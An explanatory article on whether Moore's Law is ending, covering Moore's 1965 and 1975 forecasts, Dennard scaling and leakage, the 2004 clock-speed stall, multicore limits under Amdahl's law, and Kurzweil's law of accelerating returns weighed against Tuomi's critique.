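# Is Moore's Law ending? Wozniak, Kurzweil and the growth of computing power

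## What Moore predicted in 1965 and 1975

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, an American chemist and co-founder of the chip maker Intel, who first described the trend in 1965. Chip makers kept it going for decades, largely by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. Steve Wozniak, the engineer who co-founded Apple, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes forecasts about machine intelligence, both expect that shrinking to end, but they disagree about whether computing power will then stop growing. Wozniak has argued that the end of Moore's Law will keep computers from outthinking people, while Kurzweil expects other technologies to continue the growth.

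Some of the confusion in this dispute comes from people using "Moore's Law" for at least six different quantities, when Moore's doubling applied to only one of them.

### Transistors and chips

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. In the type used in most of today's chips, the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two other terminals. On and off can stand for 1 and 0, and a few transistors wired together can perform a step of logic, such as giving a 1 only when both inputs are 1. A processor does all its work by combining such steps.

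An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon, that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Manufacturers print many copies of the circuit pattern on a thin disc called a wafer, then cut the wafer into chips. Some chips don't work because of flaws, and the share that do work is called the yield. Moore counted resistors, diodes and capacitors as components along with transistors, while modern counts usually include only transistors.

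### The paper of 1965

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor in California, and *Electronics* magazine asked him to forecast the next ten years of his industry. Integrated circuits then cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and their main buyer was the military. Moore (2006) later recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that sceptics argued the price could never come down. If only 20 percent of transistors come out working, a chip with eight of them works with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, or about one in 390,000. But Moore (1965) reported in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of single devices.

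Moore based his own argument on the cost per component. Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so the cost per component at first falls almost in inverse proportion to their number. But a more complex circuit has more places where a flaw can ruin it, so fewer chips work, and past some point this loss outweighs the savings. Moore estimated that the cost per component in 1965 was lowest at 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make as in 1965.

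A simple model, which is not in Moore's paper, shows why the cheapest size moves. Suppose that processing one chip costs $C$, that the chip has $n$ components, and that each component brings on average $d$ fatal defects. The yield is then about $e^{-dn}$, and the cost per working component is

$$\frac{C}{n}\,e^{dn}.$$

The cost per component is lowest at $n = 1/d$. If engineers halve the defects per component, the most economical chip has twice as many components, and each costs half as much. Moore's figures for 1970 show a similar pattern, but the cost falls by a smaller factor than the number of components rises. The chip has twenty times as many components, and each costs a tenth as much.

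Moore therefore expected the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component to double. He wrote that this number had risen by "roughly a factor of two per year", and he saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. Popular versions of the prediction soon left out the condition about cost. This did little harm at first, because the cost per component climbs steeply once a chip exceeds that number. Moore (1995) explained in *Lithography and the Future of Moore’s Law* that he had therefore expected the most complex chip on sale never to have many more components than the chip with the lowest cost per component.

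The line on the chart in Moore's paper starts in 1959 with a single transistor. Six yearly doublings give 64 components in 1965, and ten more give 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 in 1975, which Moore rounded to 65,000 in his forecast. The paper's text instead gives 50 components for 1965, and Microprocessor Report (2004) pointed out that ten doublings of 50 make only 51,200. Moore most likely read his forecast off the line, where the 1965 point stood for a laboratory chip with about 60 components. He later said that he had not expected the forecast to be very precise.

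### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity that starts at $N_0$ and doubles every $T$ years reaches, after $t$ years,

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}.$$

Solving the formula for $T$ gives the doubling time from any two measurements: $T = t / \log_2(N(t)/N_0)$. Small differences in $T$ produce large differences in growth over long periods. The last column of the table below follows Microprocessor Report's comparison of the three commonly used doubling times.

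| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | From 50 components in 1965, by 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024-fold | 27 trillion |
| 18 months | 59% | 102-fold | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 41% | 32-fold | 37 million |

On an ordinary chart, steady doubling looks nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same number, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Each unit on the vertical axis of Moore's 1965 chart was one doubling.

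These charts are convenient, but they can make large changes look small. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, showed the industry's revenue on one and remarked that the 1985 slump hardly stood out, although Intel had lost a third of its workforce in it. The choice of points matters too. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, noticed that Moore's 1975 chart had no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore had left those years blank because no product on the market came near the limit of what factories could make. That was reasonable for a chart of the limit. But Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted it without that qualification in two widely read articles in 1977, and readers took it for a record of chips in general. Mollick argues that the line would look much less regular if typical chips from those years were added.

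### The revision of 1975

In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, checked his ten-year forecast. The most complex chip he could plot, a memory holding 16,384 bits, had about 32,000 components. This was about half the 65,000 he had predicted, or nine doublings instead of ten. The forecast was very good considering that he had extrapolated it from a handful of early points.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then worked out where the growth since 1959 had come from. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20. Finer dimensions explained a factor of about 32, since manufacturers had narrowed their lines from some 25 micrometres to 5, and the number of components that fit on a given area rises with the inverse square of the line width. Multiplied together these make 640. Sixteen years of annual doubling require about 65,000. Moore put the missing factor of about 100 down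 to "circuit and device cleverness": designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other. (The factor is a remainder, and he measured it against the line. The 32,000 components of the real chip would leave a factor of 50.)

In 1975, Moore expected chips to keep growing and circuit lines to keep narrowing, but he expected less from cleverer design. The new memory was a charge-coupled device, which stores bits as packets of charge and passes them along rows of tightly spaced electrodes. It needs no contacts inside the array, so it had almost no empty space left to remove, and Moore allowed for at most another factor of four from design improvements. With that source of growth gone, he wrote, the doubling time might lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

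Moore's reasoning holds up well when his factors are converted into doublings. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, a factor of 32 is 5, and a factor of 100 is 6.6, which add up to the sixteen doublings. Without the factor of 100, 9.3 doublings remain over sixteen years, or one about every 21 months, which Moore rounded to two years. Three decades later, in a public conversation that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, he said the actual pace since 1975 had been one doubling about every 21 months.

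The slower pace began immediately, not around 1980 as Moore had predicted. Intel had planned larger charge-coupled memories but dropped them because radiation from the packaging material erased bits in this type of memory.

The change of slope also explains why no single doubling time in the table fits the facts. Intel's newest Itanium 2 processor had 592 million transistors in 2004, far above the figure projected from 24-month doubling and far below the one from 18-month doubling. Doubling every two years from the 32,000 components of 1975 instead gives about 740 million for 2004.

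Moore wrote in 2006 that the law "is really about economics", and nothing in physics required this regularity. He explained that chip makers in effect sell land. The price of finished silicon had stayed near a billion dollars an acre, or about 25 cents per square millimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. A company that fits twice as many transistors on that area halves the cost of each, while a company that falls a generation behind has slower and more expensive products. Once manufacturers saw the pattern, they worked to stay ahead of it and shortened the interval between generations of technology from three years to two. The law was to that extent self-fulfilling, although Moore doubted that the industry would have looked very different without his curves. By 1995 he had also come to think that money would limit the pace of progress. A typical production machine had cost about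 $12,000 in 1968, and he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years.

### The "18 months" and the six quantities

Many people quote the law with a doubling time of 18 months, but that figure appears in neither of Moore's papers. At the 2005 event, former Intel executive Dave House said that doubling the transistors every two years allowed processor performance to double about every 18 months. Intel advertised the 18-month figure because it helped sell processors, and people then applied it to transistors. Moore, who was also on stage, agreed and gave House the credit. A year earlier, Microprocessor Report had suggested that people simply split the difference between 12 and 24 months. House's account deserves more weight because he took part in the advertising.

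By 1995 Moore could joke that the term covered almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on logarithmic paper. Six of these quantities matter for the dispute between Wozniak and Kurzweil:

- Components per chip, the subject of Moore's two papers.
- Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre. Components per chip can outgrow it when chips get larger. For memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, Mollick found that density doubled about every 26 months.
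- Cost per transistor, which is the cost of a square millimetre divided by the density. If the cost of the silicon rises as fast as the density, transistors stop getting cheaper even while they keep shrinking.
- Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs through per second. It rose along with density until about 2005 and then levelled off.
- Compute per dollar, the operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Kurzweil's forecasts concern this quantity.
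- Installed compute, the total capacity of all the computers in existence. It can grow through spending alone, with no improvement in the chips.

A processor's speed can increase while its number of components stays the same. Intel's 486 processor carried out 20 million instructions per second in the version sold in 1989. Mollick records that the 1991 version carried out 41 million with the same number of transistors.

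The total number of transistors shipped can also grow faster than the number on each chip. Moore estimated that for part of the 1970s, the industry's yearly shipments of transistors rose tenfold about every three years, which is a doubling about every 11 months. The number per chip grew more slowly, but factories were also making many more chips.

A commentary in Fortune (2024) judged that Moore's Law is, strictly speaking, no longer valid, but also described computing as advancing at a "scorching pace". These judgements are compatible because the first concerns components per chip and the second concerns what computers can do. Proving that Moore's Law has ended, in Moore's own sense, would therefore not settle whether Kurzweil's forecast is right.

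## Why smaller transistors were faster until about 2005

Moore's Law concerns the number of components on a chip, not their speed. For some thirty years the components also got faster, and buyers came to expect a quicker computer from every new generation of chips. A separate rule, Dennard scaling, explains the increase in speed. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink together, it switches faster while the power per unit of area stays constant. The rule broke down around 2004, when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage.

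### Dennard's rule, step by step

In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, IBM engineer Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) studied the common type of transistor in which a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. Current flows through a channel beneath the gate once the gate voltage passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage. If only the channel is shortened, the voltage at its far end interferes with the gate's control. Dennard and his colleagues therefore divided all the lengths, including the thickness of the insulator, and the voltages by the same factor $k$. They also multiplied the concentration of the impurity atoms that set the silicon's electrical properties by $k$.

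The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same at every corresponding point. Electrons move as fast as before but have less far to go. The other quantities follow:

- Capacitance, the charge a transistor needs per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the insulator's thickness. The area falls by $k^2$ and the thickness by $k$, so capacitance falls by $k$.
- Current is proportional to the channel's width divided by its length, times the voltage squared, divided by the insulator's thickness. The ratio of width to length does not change, the squared voltage falls by $k^2$, and the thinner insulator gives back a factor of $k$. Current falls by $k$.
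- Delay is the time the current needs to move the charge, or capacitance times voltage divided by current. Two factors of $k$ in the numerator and one in the denominator leave a delay that is $k$ times shorter.
- Power per transistor is voltage times current, which falls by $k^2$.
- Power density stays the same, because $k^2$ times as many transistors fit on a given area and each uses $k^2$ times less power.

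A typical new generation of chips had $k = 1.4$. Since 1.4 squared is 1.96, about twice as many transistors fit on the same area. Each switched 1.4 times as fast on half the power, so the chip gave off no more heat per square millimetre. The chip could therefore perform about 2.8 times as many switching operations per second for the same power. A speaker quoted by insideHPC said that each generation used to improve performance per watt by the same factor of 2.8, and that the factor has since been about 1.3.

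Dennard's group tested the rule by building transistors at $k = 5$, with the channel shortened from 5 micrometres to 1. The current-voltage curves of the large and small devices nearly coincided when the small device's current and voltage scales were reduced fivefold. The group attributed the exact match in current partly to luck because they were unsure of the channel lengths. Better measurements showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less freely in the small device.

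They also found that wire delay and leakage current did not improve as transistors shrank. A wire that shrinks in every direction has $k$ times the resistance, which cancels its lower capacitance, so a signal takes as long as before to travel along it while the transistors at either end get faster. Designers could ease this by making the important wires wider. Leakage, the small current that flows through a transistor when it is off, eventually ended the scaling.

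### Why the voltage stopped falling

The industry followed Dennard's scaling rules only part of the time. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, recount that chips ran on 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s while their features shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Manufacturers could do this because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly when it switches and used about a tenth of the power of its predecessor. After the mid-1990s the supply voltage fell roughly in step with size, to about 1.3 volts in the 130-nanometre generation, and then almost stopped falling.

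The obstacle was heat energy in the electrons themselves. When a transistor is off, an energy barrier holds them back, but their energies vary at random and a few always have enough to cross. The threshold voltage sets the height of this barrier, and the number of electrons that can cross falls exponentially as it rises:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_{th}/S}, \qquad S = \frac{k_B T}{q}\ln 10.$$

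Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $q$ the charge of an electron. At room temperature $k_B T/q$ is about 26 millivolts, which makes $S$ about 60 millivolts. Each 60-millivolt cut in the threshold therefore raises leakage tenfold, and a 100-millivolt cut raises it by a factor of $10^{100/60}$, or about 46.

Real chips have a somewhat gentler slope. Horowitz and colleagues use 160 millivolts for a hundredfold change in current, or 80 for a tenfold one, so 100 millivolts changes the current by a factor of about 18. Part of the difference from the ideal slope comes from heat, since at 80 °C even an ideal transistor needs 70 millivolts for a tenfold change. The gentler slope is a disadvantage because the transistor needs a higher threshold voltage to shut off equally well.

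The formula for $S$ contains no dimension of the transistor, so shrinking cannot improve it. Dennard and colleagues saw this in 1974, when their large and small devices showed the same slope. They considered dividing the temperature by $k$ too, but cooling would have changed how easily electrons move and disrupted the rest of the scaling. They concluded that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept the leakage. Leakage then mattered mainly for memory chips, which store bits as charge that can drain away. Their scaled transistor had a threshold of about 0.4 volts, and halving it again would have raised its leakage about 2,000-fold.

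Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold doesn't work either, because the current depends on the difference between the two. With a threshold of 0.3 volts and the square law for current in Dennard's paper, cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 reduces the current to about a third, and the transistor takes roughly twice as long to switch. Designers had to compromise, and according to Horowitz and colleagues, the best compromise lets leakage reach about 30 percent of the power spent on switching. Much of the leakage in fast chips was deliberate because, up to that point, lowering the threshold allowed a lower supply voltage and saved more power than it wasted.

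*Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, a news item on Kurzweil's own website, the Kurzweil Library, quoted IBM's Bernard Meyerson as saying "Classical scaling is dead." The item attributed this to current escaping through layers only five or six atoms thick. Current does leak this way, but Horowitz and colleagues found that leakage below the threshold was still larger in most devices.

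### What a fixed voltage does to power

A transistor that switches once per clock cycle uses power proportional to $CV^2f$, where $C$ is its capacitance, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. The table applies this formula to one generation with $k = 1.4$, ignoring leakage.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock raised | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
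| Transistors per area | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | ×0.7 | ×0.7 | ×0.7 |
| Voltage | ×0.7 | ×1 | ×1 |
| Clock speed | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Power per transistor | ×0.5 | ×1 | ×0.7 |
| Power per area | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

With the voltage fixed, the energy for each switching operation now falls only by a factor of 1.4 per generation, because of lower capacitance. This is close to the 1.3 in the insideHPC quotation. Raising the clock as before therefore doubles the heat from every square millimetre in each generation and multiplies it by eight after three. Even if the clock is unchanged, the heat from every square millimetre rises by 40 percent per generation.

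Designers had already used most of the room chips had for extra heat. Clock speeds had roughly doubled with each generation, although faster transistors alone would have raised them only 1.4-fold. Designers got the rest mainly by splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps, so that less had to happen in one clock cycle. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen 30-fold as a result, even though the voltage was falling.

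*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026), the opening chapter of a standard textbook on computer design, describes the same rise in whole processors. The first microprocessors used less than a watt, and Intel's 80386 of 1985 used about 2 watts. A recent Intel server processor uses 270 watts on a chip about 2.5 centimetres across, which is near the limit of what air can cool. Some newer chips use close to 1,000 watts and need liquid cooling.

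### The cancelled processors of 2004

Intel changed course within a few months. On May 7, 2004, it dropped its next Pentium 4, code-named Tejas, and a related server chip called Jayhawk in favour of "dual-core" chips, which carry two processors (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). In October it also cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 that it had already postponed once. The fastest model would stay at 3.8 gigahertz, and Intel would improve it with more on-chip memory instead (The Register, *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*, 2004).

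Accounts of Intel's reasons differed. A spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties played no part in the May decision and that dual-core chips made more business sense. The news item in The Kurzweil Library attributed the decision to current leaking through ever smaller transistors and the resulting heat. In October Intel gave no specific reason, but an analyst quoted in Semiconductor Digest pointed to power and heat. Heat is the more convincing explanation, because both cancelled chips reportedly used more power than the Pentium 4 then on sale, which already ran hot, and clock speeds stalled at other companies too.

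Gruener noted in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* that the decision ended a run of clock speed increases that had begun with a 5-megahertz processor in 1979. Speeds rose 760-fold to 3.8 gigahertz in 25 years, doubling about every 2.6 years.

According to the textbook, the clock speed of each year's fastest processors rose by almost 40 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, then levelled off. It was 3.2 gigahertz in 2003, 3.3 in 2010 and 3.2 in 2022. Since 2008 Intel's chips have been able to exceed their normal speed for short periods, until they get too warm. This temporary speed reached 5.1 gigahertz in 2022 but grew by only about 2 percent a year after 2011. Some chips were faster than the norm, such as IBM's POWER6 at 4.7 gigahertz, but the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) still judged that clock speeds had stalled, mainly because of power.

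### Several cores and Amdahl's law

Manufacturers still had twice as many transistors in each generation, and they used them to add cores, which are complete processors on the same chip. Two slower cores can do more work per watt than one fast core because a slower core can run on a lower voltage. In an example from the textbook, cutting both voltage and clock speed by 15 percent reduces switching power to 61 percent of its original level. Two such cores use about 1.2 times the original power and can do up to 1.7 times the work.

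Core counts then climbed quickly. AMD's largest server processor had 32 cores in 2017 and 128 in 2024, or 192 of a smaller type, according to the newsletter Ignore Previous Directions. But a program gains from this only if its work can be split up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share $s$ of a program's running time has to happen in sequence and the rest divides evenly among $n$ cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

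$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}.$$

Suppose that 10 percent of a program's work is sequential. Four cores then make the program 3.1 times as fast, 16 cores make it 6.4 times as fast, and 64 cores only 8.8 times. The speedup can never reach 10, because the sequential tenth takes just as long however many cores are added. Hennessy (2020) attributed the end of the "easy" multicore era to this limit, known as Amdahl's law. Programmers also had to rewrite their programs so that the parts could run side by side, which faster clocks had not required. Some tasks, such as the arithmetic of neural networks, divide so well that Amdahl's law limits them much less.

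Adding cores did not solve the heat problem either. In 2011 the National Research Council warned that multicore chips would reach their total power limit within a few years. As the last column of the table shows, if voltage and clock speed stay the same, a new generation fits twice as many transistors but produces 1.4 times the heat, so about 30 percent of them have to be idle at any moment to keep the heat constant. Raising the clock speed by a factor of 1.4 as well would leave half of them idle. Engineers call these unused parts "dark silicon". Processors now routinely stop the clock in idle sections, and some cut the power to them entirely, because idle transistors still leak current. In high-performance chips, leakage can account for up to half of all power use.

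The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that chips with ever more transistors would have melted without Dennard scaling. This is true of chips whose transistors all switch at full speed, but manufacturers kept adding transistors after 2004 by relying on dark silicon, leaving many transistors idle or running them slowly.

### The measured slowdown

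The best long record of how this affected speed is in the textbook, which combines the results of SPEC, a set of standard test programs, for the fastest processors from 1978 to 2022. The doubling times below are calculated from the textbook's growth rates.

| Period | Growth in performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
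| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 8.0 years |

Performance rose about 15-fold between 2003 and 2022. At the earlier rate of 52 percent a year, it would have risen nearly 3,000-fold. The figures since 2007 also overstate single-core performance, because the best results have come from software that automatically spreads part of the work over several cores. Some years were worse than the average. Slashdot's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018) quotes Patterson, one of the textbook's authors, as saying that performance grew 3 percent the previous year.

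Heat explains the break in 2003 better than it explains the whole decline. The authors also attribute the decline to a shortage of instructions in ordinary programs that a processor can carry out at the same time, then to Amdahl's law after 2011 and the slowing of Moore's Law after 2015. They date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004, whereas Hennessy gave about 2012 in lecture slides from January 2026. The two dates are compatible if the earlier one marks when voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor size and the later one marks when almost no gains remained.

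Transistor counts show no such break in the 2000s. The textbook lists 42 million transistors for a Pentium 4 of 2001 and 1.17 billion for a Core i7 of 2010, a 28-fold increase. The count doubled about every 23 months, slightly faster than the two years Moore projected in 1975. Most people took Moore's Law to promise more speed as well, but the clock speed of these chips rose only from 1.5 to 3.3 gigahertz over the same nine years, and the industry had made nearly all of that gain by 2004.

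## Kurzweil's case for continued growth, 1999 to 2011

Before clock speeds levelled off around 2004, Ray Kurzweil had argued that computing power would keep growing after any single technology stopped improving. He named this argument the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), then developed it in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil uses the word paradigm for a technology of computing, such as vacuum tubes or integrated circuits. According to his law, information technologies improve exponentially across successive paradigms, although each paradigm reaches a limit.

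Kurzweil's interest in technology trends was practical at first. An inventor needs a product that makes sense when it is finished, and he noted that the world usually looks different three or four years after the work begins. He therefore began to model how fast technologies improve.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's Law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. He asked whether the exponential growth of computing would end too, and answered, "Don't bet on it." By 2006, Intel was predicting that transistor features would stop shrinking by 2022. In a talk that year, Kurzweil (2006) said, "Will that be the end of Moore's Law? Yes." He said computing would then move to the next paradigm and keep growing.

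### The chart of 49 machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers, which he divides into five paradigms. The horizontal axis gives the year, and the logarithmic vertical axis gives the calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. He considers compute per dollar a better measure than the number of transistors because it also captures improvements in how designers use them.

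| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | The machines that processed the 1890 US census |
| Relays, switches moved by an electromagnet | A British codebreaking machine of around 1940 |
| Vacuum tubes, which control a current inside an evacuated bulb | The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS in 1952 |
| Separate transistors | The computers used in the first space launches |
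| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

(Kurzweil identified the codebreaking machine as "Robinson" and credited it with breaking the Enigma cipher. British codebreakers in fact built Robinson to attack a different German cipher.)

Moore's Law covers only the last row. The growth had begun decades earlier, when the builders of relay and vacuum tube machines had no shared schedule to follow. This is a good argument against treating the growth as merely a target that chip makers set for themselves. Kurzweil was responding to Randy Isaac of IBM, who had described Moore's Law as a set of industry expectations and goals.

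The points did not form a straight line but curved upward. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. He fitted a formula to the data, which can be written as

$$\log_{10} C = 6 \times 3.4^{(y-1900)/100} - 11,$$

where $C$ is the number of calculations per second for $1,000 and $y$ is the year. For 1900 it gives one calculation every 28 hours or so, and for 2000 about 2.5 billion per second. That is a 250-trillion-fold increase, or 48 doublings. The formula's doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, because the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

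Kurzweil wrote that every 24 months a chip got twice as many transistors, and that they ran twice as fast because electrons had less far to travel. Together these changes quadrupled computing power in two years, which accounts for the yearly doubling. Shorter distances explain only part of the extra speed. The gain in speed accounted for half of the yearly doubling, and it largely stopped about three years after the essay appeared.

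### The argument, premise by premise

Kurzweil presented the law as a general feature of evolution, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. The part that concerns computers is as follows:

1. Each paradigm follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off as engineers exhaust its potential.
2. When a paradigm nears its limit, researchers come under pressure to find another, and a new paradigm takes over.
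3. Better computers help engineers design the next computers, so the power already achieved speeds up further progress.
4. As computing becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.
5. Compute per dollar therefore keeps growing exponentially, or faster, while individual paradigms come and go.

The least controversial part of Kurzweil's argument is that each technology follows an S-curve. He said himself that Moore's Law is an S-curve, and clock speed clearly followed one. The disputes are about the data, the succession of one technology by the next, and the feedback in which computers help create better computers.

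### Whether the chart fits because of the choice of machines

In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) recalled that he plotted the 49 devices while considering the origin of Moore's Law, and that the longer pattern became apparent when he did so. He had therefore not predicted the curve before collecting the machines. He also chose famous machines, and a machine that is unusually powerful for its price is more likely to become famous. Moore's 1975 chart had a similar weakness.

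If a poor choice of machine made the frontier of its day look ten times better or worse than it was, the error would equal about 3.3 doublings. The century had 48 doublings, so such an error at one end would change the average doubling time of 2.1 years by less than two months. No plausible selection of machines could produce a 250-trillion-fold increase if computing power had not grown.

Kurzweil's chart is strong evidence that compute per dollar grew enormously across several technologies, but much weaker evidence that the growth kept speeding up. His middle period runs for only 16 years, from 1950 to 1966, and contains eight doublings, so the same error at one end would change its doubling time from two years to 1.4 or 3.4. His longer-range forecasts depend on both the growth and its acceleration.

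The meaning of the vertical axis is also somewhat unclear. A mechanical calculator needed a person to enter the numbers, while a later computer could run a stored program on its own. Even for modern processors, a million instructions per second can represent different amounts of work, because one instruction may handle a single bit or a thousand.

### Tuomi's objection

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi claimed that debating when Moore's Law would end was pointless because it "never was valid". Tuomi had worked at Nokia's research centre for fourteen years and was then a visiting scientist at the European Commission. He tested the popular versions of the law against data on transistor counts, processor speed and prices.

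Tuomi took his transistor counts from Intel's list of processors. In the first decade after 1971, the number per processor doubled about every 22 months. After the 80386 appeared, the doubling time was closer to 33 months, and for the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it was about 54 months. The count then rose quickly again, largely because Intel moved memory from separate chips onto the processor itself. One version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and another released a couple of months later had 19 million. Tuomi concluded that transistor counts had not grown at a steady exponential rate.

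He also pointed out that the makers of such charts have a lot of freedom in dating a chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip became available in 1976, but its sales suggest that it was cheapest to make around 1983. Moore's original claim was about the cheapest chip, so the later date might be the right one. With a seven-year range for each chip, chart makers have plenty of room to pick dates that bring the points closer to a straight line.

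Tuomi's figures nevertheless support Moore more than his conclusion does. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and he counted 42 million for the Pentium 4 in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one about every 24.5 months. Doubling every 18 months would have given roughly 1.5 billion transistors, so Tuomi did refute the popular figure. But by his own calculation, Moore's two-year rule was off by only about 10 million transistors for the Pentium 4. It was less accurate for the Pentium II in 1997, predicting more than twice as many transistors as the chip had. The two-year doubling thus held over the three decades as a whole, though not within each one, and it continued until at least 2010.

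Kurzweil's essay had already addressed objections about transistor counts. He treated the number and size of transistors as only contributing factors, and tracked how much computing speed a given sum of money buys. That measure also includes gains from putting memory on the processor, overlapping instructions and working in parallel, so computing power per dollar could still grow quickly in a decade when transistors improved slowly.

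Tuomi's data on speed and prices are more relevant to Kurzweil's claim. Intel's ratings in millions of instructions per second grew about tenfold in the first ten years of its processors, doubling roughly every three years, and after 1982 they did not rise for three and a half years. Tuomi doubted that anyone could define processing power well enough to say that it had grown exponentially. By the early 1990s, computer makers had become so skilled at tuning their software to the standard SPEC tests that some of the test programs mainly measured that skill.

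For prices, Tuomi relied on economists who adjust for quality. They estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as a faster processor or more memory, and then calculate how fast the price of a fixed set of features falls. Ernst Berndt and two colleagues had done this for desktop computers sold from 1976 to 1999, and Ariel Pakes had done it for personal computers from 1995 to 2000. Tuomi used their annual rates to calculate how long prices took to halve, and found no period as short as 18 months.

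He converts annual price declines to halving times incorrectly. For a fall of 41 percent, for example, he gives the halving time for a price that is divided by 1.41 each year, but a 41 percent fall multiplies the price by 0.59. The last column below gives the corrected halving times.

| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Halving time according to Tuomi | Corrected halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
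| Berndt and colleagues, 1976–1989 | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1989–1994 | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, 1994–1999 | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| Pakes, 1995–2000 | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

The correction changes the result for the late 1990s. By Berndt and colleagues' figures, desktop computer prices were then halving in less than the popular 18 months, and the pace had been increasing for two decades, as Kurzweil would expect. But Pakes found a much slower fall in nearly the same years. Tuomi was right that the methods give results too different to establish a precise rate. The rate also varied widely from year to year, with quality-adjusted microprocessor prices falling 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995.

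These indexes also measure how much buyers value an improvement, while Kurzweil's chart measures compute per dollar. If doubling a processor's speed adds only a third to what buyers will pay for a computer, the price index records an improvement of a third, while the chart records a full doubling. Compute per dollar can grow exponentially while its value to the user grows far less. Moore complained that a Pentium running at 196 megahertz did many things more slowly than his old 60-megahertz machine because the newer software needed much more computing power.

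Emerson (2003), in *Technological Acceleration*, announced that Kurzweil would debate his law with Tuomi and the biologist Michael Denton at a conference at Stanford. The disagreement was partly about time scales. Tuomi found uneven growth in three decades of data from one industry, while Kurzweil used a century of data, which smoothed out the unevenness. Uneven growth within a decade is compatible with an exponential trend over a century, but it makes the trend a poor guide to any particular decade.

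### Whether five paradigms imply a sixth

In a series of five paradigms, one has replaced another only four times. Laplace's rule of thumb puts the chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ trials at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 5/6, or about 83 percent, after four successes. But the rule assumes that the trials are alike and that nothing else is known about the next one, and neither is true here.

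The count is also high, because a relay is an electromechanical device and an integrated circuit is a set of transistors made on one piece of silicon. If we count only changes in the kind of switch, there have been two, from moving parts to vacuum tubes and from tubes to transistors. The rule then gives 75 percent, based on very little evidence. People also look for such patterns in computing because computing kept improving. Airliners improved through several technologies too, but they have cruised at roughly 900 kilometres per hour since the late 1950s.

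Kurzweil expects a successor because a stall creates pressure to find one. His favourite example is the vacuum tube. Engineers shrank tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then computer makers adopted the transistor, which until then had a niche use in radios. But he dates the transistor to around 1947, several years before the vacuum tube computer of the 1952 election. Computer makers were fortunate that a better switch was already on sale, and pressure from a stall in computing can explain why they adopted it but not why anyone invented it.

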